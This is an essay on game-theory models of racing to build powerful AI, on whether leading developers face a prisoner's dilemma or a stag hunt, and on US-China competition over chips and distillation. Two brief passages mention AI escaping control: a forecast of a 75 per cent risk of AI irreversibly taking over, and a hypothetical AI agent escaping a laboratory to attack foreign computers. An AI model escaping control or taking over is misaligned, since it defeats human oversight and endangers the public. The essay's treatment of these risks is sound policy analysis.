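Two executives can agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about whether to slow down or speed up, because they expect different things of their rivals. A company that slows down might lose its market to a competitor, lose almost nothing, or persuade the competitor by example to slow down too. Researchers compare these possibilities using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

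### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

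A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds the AI safely, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that there are n teams. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

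s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. More teams or more enmity (e) between them makes disaster more likely. A higher μ, which means skill matters more in the race, makes it less likely because skimping on safety then gains a team little. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent.

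Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Setting μ to 2 and e to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that can see a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay in front, while a team that cannot tell whether the race is close has less reason to. Lower enmity reduces the danger, and halving it cuts the two-team risks from 33 and 42 per cent to 19 and 23 per cent. More teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

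The model explains why competitors might take risks they all regret, but it only loosely matches how AI companies compete. In the model, each team chooses once, the race has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers revise their plans every few months, several of them make money at once, and a careless company in third place could also do great harm.

### An illustrative example with two companies

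A smaller example shows how the best choice changes with the cost of a disaster. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Two equal companies each decide to go fast or slow. The winner's prize is worth 100, and a disaster costs each company D. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent if both go slow, 15 per cent if one goes fast and 20 per cent if both do. A company that goes fast alone wins 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the chances are even. Each company's payoff is:

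(1 − risk) × 100 × chance of winning − risk × D

If both go slow, for instance, each gets 0.95 × 100 × 0.5 − 0.05D, or 47.5 − 0.05D. The table gives one company's payoff in all four cases for three values of D.

| This company | Its rival | Payoff | D = 100 | D = 300 | D = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 47.5 − 0.05D | 42.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Fast | Slow | 68 − 0.15D | 53 | 23 | −22 |
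| Slow | Fast | 17 − 0.15D | 2 | −28 | −73 |
| Fast | Fast | 40 − 0.2D | 20 | −20 | −80 |

If the rival goes slow, going slow is better when 47.5 − 0.05D is more than 68 − 0.15D, which means D is above 205. If the rival goes fast, going slow is better when 17 − 0.15D is more than 40 − 0.2D, which means D is above 460.

When D is below 205, each company does better by going fast, whatever the other does. At a D of 100, both therefore go fast and get 20, although both would get 42.5 if they went slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down would not solve it, because each company would gain 10.5 by going fast anyway, even if it were certain that the other would go slow. An agreement would need a penalty larger than that gain.

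When D is between 205 and 460, each company wants to go slow if the other does and fast if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Neither company wants to speed up if the other is slowing down, so they need reassurance more than punishment. They need less reassurance as D rises. At a D of 250, a company should go slow only if it thinks its rival is at least 70 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 46 per cent at 300 and 13 per cent at 400.

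Above 460, each company goes slow even if its rival races. It will probably lose the prize, but racing would add too much to a danger it shares. This threshold depends heavily on how much risk the second racing company adds. In the example, it raises the risk from 15 to 20 per cent. If one racing company alone raised the risk to 19 per cent, the threshold would rise from 460 to 2,380, because a careful rival could do very little to prevent a disaster.

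D also depends on whose losses an executive counts. A company that counts only its shareholders' losses faces the judgment-proof problem and might put D below the prize, so it would be in the prisoner's dilemma. An executive who counts everyone's life would put D far above 460. If D is above 950, the payoff is negative even when both companies go slow, so it would be better if neither built the technology. The example has no option to stop, but many people who want a pause believe the stakes are this high.

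Now suppose, as Zuckerberg does, that caution doesn't reduce a company's market share, so each company has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever it does. Against a slow rival, a company gets 47.5 − 0.05D by going slow and 42.5 − 0.15D by going fast. Against a fast rival, it gets 42.5 − 0.15D by going slow and 40 − 0.2D by going fast. Going slow is better at any D, even zero, because a disaster would also destroy the prize. The premise doesn't have to be exactly true. At a D of 100, a company should still slow down alone if its fast rival would win less than about 59 per cent of the time.

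### Where the leaders fit

Hassabis and Amodei have described something close to a stag hunt, in which each developer would rather pause if all the others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, an executive would want to keep going while the others paused. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said, "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

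Remarks at a conference are weaker evidence than actions. Amodei's answer also fits poorly with his November essay, in which he called a pause both undesirable and infeasible.

Amodei's remedies have also changed. In September he relied on embedded evaluators and voluntary standards, which would suit a stag hunt because they reassure each company about the others. The law he proposed in November is closer to what a prisoner's dilemma requires. If Anthropic ever kept his promise to stop, it would be acting as if D were above 460, but he doesn't think D is that high now.

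Altman prefers that developers reach an agreement without waiting for legislation. That makes sense in a stag hunt, where each developer would rather slow down if the others do, but it would probably fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by continuing whatever the others do. OpenAI went slightly further than a stag hunt requires when it paused some work in September without knowing what its rivals would do. Musk endorsed the call but doubts that research will slow, which is consistent with liking the idea and having no reason to go first.

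Other people in the field disagree about whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond wrote, in a post reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, that the leading American companies feel locked in one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed in the same newsletter. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that nobody at a frontier laboratory can rationally work on capabilities, and that if one laboratory stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. Mowshowitz did not yet agree that stopping alone was rational, but over the previous two weeks he had become much less sure that it wasn't.

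Zuckerberg's view differs from all of these. He wrote that Meta delayed Muse because waiting was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", as Mathur reported. If caution also benefits the company, it faces no dilemma. Recursive self-improvement is the exception, because in his August essay he treats restraint there as having large downsides.

Huang's position depends on the risk. If the chance of disaster is zero at every speed, each company should go fast, and neither is worse off when both do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which a similar result can hold when the risk is above zero. Two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round, for nine rounds on average, and compete for a prize of 100. If both always choose safety, each can expect 59 points. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect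 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so racing is better for both until the risk passes about 13 per cent.

That threshold applies only to this game's payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game, in which disaster strikes only the company in front. A risk that also threatened the loser, or the public, would justify restraint much sooner.

### Rivals that watch each other

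In the two-company example, each company chooses once, without seeing what the other does, but real companies can respond to each other's choices. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's-dilemma account of AI partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country that speeds up may gain less than it expects.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, built this kind of response into a model prompted by Amodei's September essay. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than a race. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both companies' profits permanently. Unless that happens, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its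 rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

They express the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two limits:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is the extra profit growth that both companies get by racing together instead of keeping level with safety.
- (1 − g)α is the extra growth that one company gets by racing when its rival will race anyway.

Of racing and pacing, only racing is stable below the lower limit, and only pacing is stable above the upper limit. Between the limits, both are stable, so which one happens depends on expectations.

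In one of their examples, the hazard lies between the limits. A company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 times its current profits, compared with 0.345 times if it races, so slowing down alone costs it about 1.5 per cent. But under their formula, two tied companies that slow down together permanently each get 0.40 times their current profits, about 16 per cent more than from racing. Companies can therefore miss out on a large shared gain because each fears the small loss from slowing down alone.

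In the low-risk range, companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model race because both earn more by racing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both would earn more by holding back. Whenever both would earn more by pacing, they can sustain it, because each knows that the other will start to race if it does. So companies that can see clearly what the other is doing may escape a dilemma that would trap them if they chose only once. They still have to get out of the race they are already in, since racing can remain stable too.

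Secrecy makes pacing much harder. In an extension of the model, a company's new capabilities become visible only when it releases a product. A company that cheats can race unobserved until then, and it keeps its lead after the other company finds out. In the middle range of risk, pacing collapses once detection takes long enough. This concern is realistic, given how much Anthropic's unreleased models affected METR's estimate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could speed up detection, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, so a report that the company has heavily redacted would help less.

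Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, which appears to contradict this. But in their model each team chooses only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting precautions. Companies that interact repeatedly can also use information to reward restraint, and an evaluator would help them do so by confirming that a rival is keeping to a limit. Without an agreement, a leaderboard showing a rival two points behind could still make the race more dangerous.

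Trust matters as well as visibility. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that cannot restart once they stop. Each suspects the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two reasonable companies are very unlikely to race endlessly.

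Better monitoring can do harm in the intermediate case. A company that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when monitoring is faster still. Pacing should be less vulnerable to this problem than a permanent halt, because a company that slows down first can speed up again if nobody follows.

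Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the companies know how dangerous each level of capability is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety improves at the same speed whatever the companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of two equal players, makes a similar assumption. If advances in safety depend on stronger AI models, as Pachocki suggests, pacing would be worth less than Fudenberg and Koh calculate. It would be worth more if companies moved staff and money into safety while they waited.

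### Leaders and followers

Treating the companies as equals is another simplification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower. The players are states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, though the same reasoning can apply to companies. A player that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI experts.

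For two equal players who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give a pattern like the one in the two-company example. Both race if the harm from a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if the other does. Above that, each pauses even if the other races. If the players are less sure that superintelligence is possible, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to succeed. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them.

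The result changes when one player is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both went at the same speed. If a disaster would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses regardless of what the follower does, and the follower races. The leader is likely to win anyway and has little reason to risk a disaster, but racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

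This suggests that companies somewhat behind the frontier could be the hardest to bring into an agreement, even if their executives are no more reckless than anyone else. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Airlines care about safety and aircraft makers face enormous lawsuits, so the case is also evidence against Zuckerberg's view that customers and liability are enough.

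The leading AI companies are nearly level, though. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* concluded that no single model could pull away from the others, and suggested that AI models might become interchangeable commodities. If so, a company gains less from being first for a few months and loses less by slowing down. But Roussel and colleagues also found that the temptation to race is strongest when the players are nearly level.

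The model has important limits, most of them listed in the paper. It has only two players, who each choose once and agree on how bad a disaster would be, and the race ends when one succeeds. According to the paper, more players would probably leave less room for a pause.

### What a delay costs

The 80 per cent chance in the two-company example is an assumption, but recent scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index allow a rough estimate of how far a real delay would set a company back. The best public score had been rising by 14 points a year, so a company that made no progress for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, would fall about 1.6 points behind that trend. If the best score were rising twice as fast, the company would fall about 3.2 points behind.

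Six weeks would therefore have used up between a third and two-thirds of the five-point lead that Claude Fable 5.2 had over GPT-6 Astra in November. The loss could be larger if progress has sped up further. Anthropic's best public score rose 13 points in about four months, from 161 for Fable 5 in The Decoder's July report to 174. At that rate, six weeks would amount to about 4.5 points, or nearly the whole lead, although two scores are a poor basis for a trend.

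These figures exaggerate what a company loses by pacing, because pacing does not stop all of its research. If Anthropic's pretraining delay set it back only two or three days, as Lifland estimated, the loss would amount to between 0.1 and 0.2 points, which no customer would notice.

Anthropic's lead was also short-lived, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 about a week later. OpenAI was already preparing its model when Fable 5.2 came out, but the scores covered only released models. If Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 six weeks later, OpenAI would have led the public ranking for about five weeks. First place often changes hands anyway. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

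Zuckerberg is therefore close to right about short delays. When the leading models overtake each other every few weeks, a company that takes six more weeks to fix a fault will probably keep most of its customers, and it doesn't need its rivals to agree. His premise is much less plausible for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks alignment research could use. A year without progress would set a company back 14 points at the old rate and 28 at double that rate, roughly three to six times Anthropic's November lead. Few companies could withstand that if they paused alone. Going at half speed would halve the yearly loss, but it would take two years to gain the same amount of time.

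Even a short delay could do serious harm to a company's position if advances in AI begin to greatly speed up further AI research. A company that started six weeks late might then fall further behind every month, and its index score on the day it started would greatly understate how much ground it would lose. The index cannot show whether AI research is close to speeding up in this way.

### More companies and different beliefs

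Cooperation in a stag hunt becomes harder as more companies take part. At a D of 300, a company in the two-company example needs to be 46 per cent confident that its rival will slow down. If it had four rivals who decided independently, and a single defector would spoil the benefit of cooperating, it would need about 82 per cent confidence in each of them. The threat to race if somebody cheats also works less well in a group, because carrying it out punishes the companies that kept their word.

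Disagreement about the danger is harder to overcome. Suppose the head of one company accepts the example's risks, and the head of the other thinks each is only a tenth as large. Both put D at 600. The first slows down whatever the second does, because 600 is above both limits, 205 and 460. For the second, the limits rise to about 2,900 and 5,900, so it goes fast whatever the first does. If the first is right about the risks, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent, three times what it would be if both slowed down, and the less worried company wins 80 per cent of the time.

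Verification would not change this outcome, because the second executive already knows the rival is going slow. Persuasion might, if evidence from incidents and tests brought their estimates closer together. Otherwise somebody would have to make going fast less profitable, for example through a law with penalties. Amodei and Huang disagree more than these two executives do, and reassurance about Anthropic's behaviour would give Huang no reason to slow down.

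## What each side assumes about China

An agreement among American companies would not bind a developer in China, and neither would an American law. Opponents of a slowdown often treat this as decisive, because they expect China to overtake the United States. Their conclusion depends on four claims that people tend to run together:

- Chinese developers are close behind.
- They would keep advancing if American companies slowed down.
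- They could do so without American chips and models.
- Whoever gets ahead will stay ahead.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For instance, a developer could be six months behind and still be unable to take the lead.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated the American lead at about four to eight months. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, has put it at six to nine months. Huang has called China "nanoseconds behind", a far smaller gap than any of these estimates.

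If AI advances faster, Chinese developers could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. Six and a half months amounted to about 7.6 points at the Epoch index's old rate of 14 points a year, and amounts to about 15 at twice that rate. The US lead may also be longer than public tests suggest, since Anthropic's unreleased models were well ahead of its released ones when METR studied them.

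A model that is six months behind can still win customers. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, and American companies use them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that in November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called the use of these models a security risk and wanted to bar them from federal contract work.

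This popularity makes a slowdown riskier for American developers. If they held back new models, some of their customers could switch to Chinese ones long before China had the best model. But the popularity does not show that China is about to take the technical lead, and it brings in little money. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

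### How much China depends on American chips and models

The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, twice the actual gap. Much of the difference may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would. These estimates are consistent because progress depends roughly on how many times computing power doubles, and a fourfold increase takes two doublings, half the number needed for a sixteenfold increase.

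Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.AI). That number indicates the scale of the suspected distillation but doesn't measure how much it improved any model. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of original changes to its architecture. Chinese laboratories have contributed ideas of their own, and mtslive's *America First* notes that American developers have adopted several of them.

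China's dependence on American chips is easier to document. 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. This year Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and smugglers supplied other chips. Above all, Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there.

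A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this renting by requiring a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips located abroad. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already provided such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case.

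Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with its operations said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign access. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would normally come around January 2027, but the same person thought it could slip to the middle of that year.

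This is an anonymous forecast of the worst case. Officials may grant some licences, and Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu's delay is better evidence of dependence because it has already happened. One source told The Business Times that the company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. Yet Chinese developers can evidently make up for some of what they lose, since on 23 November Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models three to four times its size.

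Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects updates to existing models, while restricting computing power mainly affects the large training runs behind new ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek are less exposed than Moonshot to limits on computing power because they have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Huawei still has a supply problem, since only about 16 per cent of the AI chips it made this year used Chinese memory.

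### What would happen if American companies slowed down

If Chinese developers learn from American models, slower American progress would give them less to learn from. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, although the lead is only four to eight months. On these figures, China would progress at one-third to two-thirds of the current American pace without new American models. American developers could therefore slow to half speed and stay ahead for years, or indefinitely if China's pace is near the bottom of that range.

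But the year is a judgement by forecasters who favour a slowdown, and China's pace might change. Its government might spend much more if it saw a chance to take the lead. mtslive makes a similar argument for American pacing but admits that it is speculation, based mostly on "a few interesting tweets". It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. This would be very useful, because the answer determines whether the United States could slow AI development worldwide without a treaty.

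How companies slow down also matters. If they kept releasing their best models but improved them more slowly, Chinese developers could close the remaining gap by copying. If they instead kept those models to themselves, Chinese developers would have less to copy, but this would create the concentration of power that Zuckerberg fears.

Theft by China could shrink the lead that the United States gains by racing. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government, so China might steal a very capable model soon after an American company built it. If the companies used a slower period to improve their security, the United States could have a larger lead when a lead matters most.

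The evidence on how much Beijing values speed is mixed. In January the United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. A government that valued fast AI progress above everything else would have let them buy it. This doesn't show that China would slow down if America did, since independence from American suppliers would also help it race later.

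### Whether the leader would stay ahead

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced AI to a country of 100 million geniuses, tens of millions of whom could work on military strategy, weapons and drones. He thought a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. But three years is more than five times the present gap, and the comparison is little help in judging what a six-month lead would achieve.

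A six-month lead could be decisive if AI began improving itself very quickly, because the leader might make years' worth of progress before anyone caught up. If the acceleration levelled off, China would probably have similar models before the United States could turn its advantage into factories and weapons. Mythos, which Anthropic built earlier this year, was the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and 80,000 Hours expects China to match it within months.

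The day after Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) agreed in *The Race to What?* that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. But he thought Amodei had not done enough to show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh them. This last question is harder for Trump than for Amodei, who wants to slow down because developers might lose control of AI.

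China may be trying to lead in using AI in factories, robots and drones while staying a year or two behind in the models themselves. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten essay written before this year's dispute, describes this strategy. It is sensible if AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, but reckless if superintelligence is coming soon. The essay claims that people in China generally don't expect superintelligence, with the notable exception of Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek.

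### Opposite strategies from the same rivalry

Amodei sees the American lead as giving developers time to work on safety. His September essay called for democracies to keep the lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace development, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect models from theft and suppress unauthorised distillation.

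Amodei held much the same view of chips before he called for a slowdown. In early 2025, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that DeepSeek's success had made export controls on chips more important. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) reported that he wrote in a July 2026 letter that China could not build more powerful models than America's without American chips. If he is right, American developers have more room to slow down than talk of a race suggests. His claim also weakens one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, which is that it would let an authoritarian state take the lead. A halt of a few months would be unlikely to do so if China needs about a year to catch up and cannot go further without American chips.

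President Trump wants to keep the lead by continuing to race. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and argued that winning would help to address the risks. He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and said critics were describing things that "won't happen". He wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*.

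Trump's argument is stronger without the claim that the risks are imaginary. The leading country has the best tools for defending itself, more influence over international standards, and the freedom to slow down later without falling behind. Amodei agrees with most of this, but that freedom improves safety only if the country is willing to use it. He wants to start using the lead to slow down now, whereas Trump has named no danger that would persuade him to do so.

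No head of a leading American developer has made quite the same argument as Trump. Huang's conclusion is the closest. Trump called him during a conference on 14 September and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But Huang argues for speed mainly because he doubts the danger, and he wants to sell China more Nvidia chips so that its developers keep using American technology. Zuckerberg also fears losing the lead, but he would let each company delay a model that needs more work. Altman does not think competition justifies recklessness.

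Sacks, who does not run an AI developer, is closer to Trump. He replied to Amodei that companies worried about their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This advice is hard to reconcile with his warning that "every month counts" against China. If Anthropic and OpenAI followed it, the American lead would shrink just as it would under a formal agreement.

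American policy on chips has been inconsistent. The administration approved H200 sales in January and tightened the rules on renting chips in November. As AI adviser, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Someone who thinks a few months' delay would be disastrous should also object to selling a rival the chips it needs to catch up.

### Whether safety measures would cost the United States its lead

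Astral Codex Ten estimated that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost a large developer about $25 million, while training OpenAI's next major model would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. After conversations with people at AI companies, it raised the testing estimate to 1 per cent of training costs to allow for staff and delays, and added another 1 per cent for outside audits and for tracking the location of chips. After spending that 2 per cent, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

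The essay equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, so 2 per cent more computing power for China would shorten the US lead by about three to six days. Large chip exports could reduce the advantage from tenfold to about twofold, eventually shortening the lead by 8 to 17 months. The conversion is rough, but the gap between days and months is so large that even a considerable error would not close it.

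These figures cover only testing and disclosure, so using them to defend a slowdown would be a mistake. Lifland expected Amodei's waiting period to cause a two-month delay, which is nearly a third of a lead of six and a half months. Amodei's extra year or two would use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace. Even on the AI Futures Project's more favourable estimate, a complete American halt could last only a year, the lower end of Amodei's range, before China caught up.

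The AI Futures Project also gave an illustrative example of how much the time might reduce the risk. In it, a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts would carry a 75 per cent risk of AI irreversibly taking over, while careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 per cent with the United States still ahead. For people who share this level of concern, that is a reason for the United States to slow down alone, but a national slowdown would still seem to leave far too much danger.

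### The response from China

The Chinese government criticised the part of Amodei's essay about China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

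Chinese officials did not deny that AI is dangerous. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. A top security official also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. The Chinese government thus presents safety and access to technology as parts of the same problem, while Amodei wants cooperation on safety and restrictions on access.

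President Xi Jinping has proposed a global pact on AI governance and urged countries to support open-source development, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. These aims may conflict, because an agreement limiting access to the most dangerous models would restrict the openness China promotes.

Chinese developers have said more about their engineering than about the pace of AI development. Moonshot and Zhipu have described their model designs, but those descriptions don't show whether either company would accept a limit that also applied to American rivals. Their release plans suggest that both intend to keep advancing, but OpenAI and Anthropic had similar plans when their leaders called for a coordinated slowdown. Liang's belief in superintelligence could make him more worried about the danger or more determined to build it first.

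Before a summit with Xi in late September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi was more cautious. He said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round planned for November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both announced this, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News'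 *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

This hotline would help if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, because the Chinese government might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. It would not slow anyone down, and it depends on each government choosing to report its own failures. But it shows that the two countries can agree when both benefit and neither has to give up any capabilities.

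### Asking for cooperation while restricting chips

In November Amodei welcomed the hotline and wrote in the same essay that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The two policies can support each other. A country that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to end it, and selling China the chips first would give up something the United States could offer in return for an agreement.

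In his June essay, Amodei described what such an offer might look like. Democracies would form a coalition that shared chips among its members, denied them to adversaries, and made membership steadily more attractive until, ideally, the whole world joined. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression as well as coordinate on safety. The Chinese government would therefore have to change how it rules to get the chips, which is a much larger demand than limiting how fast it develops AI. If Amodei wants to use chips to obtain a safety agreement, he needs a separate offer that China could accept without joining the coalition.

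Critics also question whether China poses the kind of threat that would justify the controls. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country and does not show that the country endangers others. The distinction is fair, but a government's conduct at home is still some evidence of what it might do with much greater power. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might negotiate, but it might also race harder, as the trailing country does in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

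Washington could first propose common limits and say that it would tighten the controls only if China refused. China would then know how to avoid tighter controls. Controls that stay in place whatever China does look more like containment and give China less reason to cooperate. But while the talks dragged on, China could stockpile chips and train stronger models.

The AI Impacts blog asks what prevents the heads of the leading American developers from trying to arrange a mutual pause with China's leader, Xi Jinping. One answer is that company heads cannot promise what their government will do. Another is that it would be hard to persuade Xi to pause while China is behind. Limiting the pace of development equally in both countries would preserve the American lead, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips, subject to inspection, or a share of the benefits from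 more capable models.

American chips may also lose value as an incentive, because Beijing will have less to gain from them if it becomes clear in 2027 that Chinese systems can train leading models. Washington therefore has a reason to offer them soon.

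## Commercial interests behind the positions

Many critics of a coordinated slowdown think its supporters are protecting their businesses. A slowdown would help keep the leading companies ahead, whatever their executives think of the danger, and suppliers to the industry would sell less. If companies are following their commercial interests, market leaders should support a slowdown and followers and suppliers should oppose it, but this prediction could prove wrong.

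### The charge applied to six companies

| Company | Place in the market | Expected position | Actual position | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | Support | Support | Yes |
| OpenAI | Leader | Support | Support | Yes |
| Meta | Follower | Oppose | Oppose | Yes |
| Nvidia | Supplier | Oppose | Oppose | Yes |
| xAI | Follower and supplier | Oppose | Support | No |
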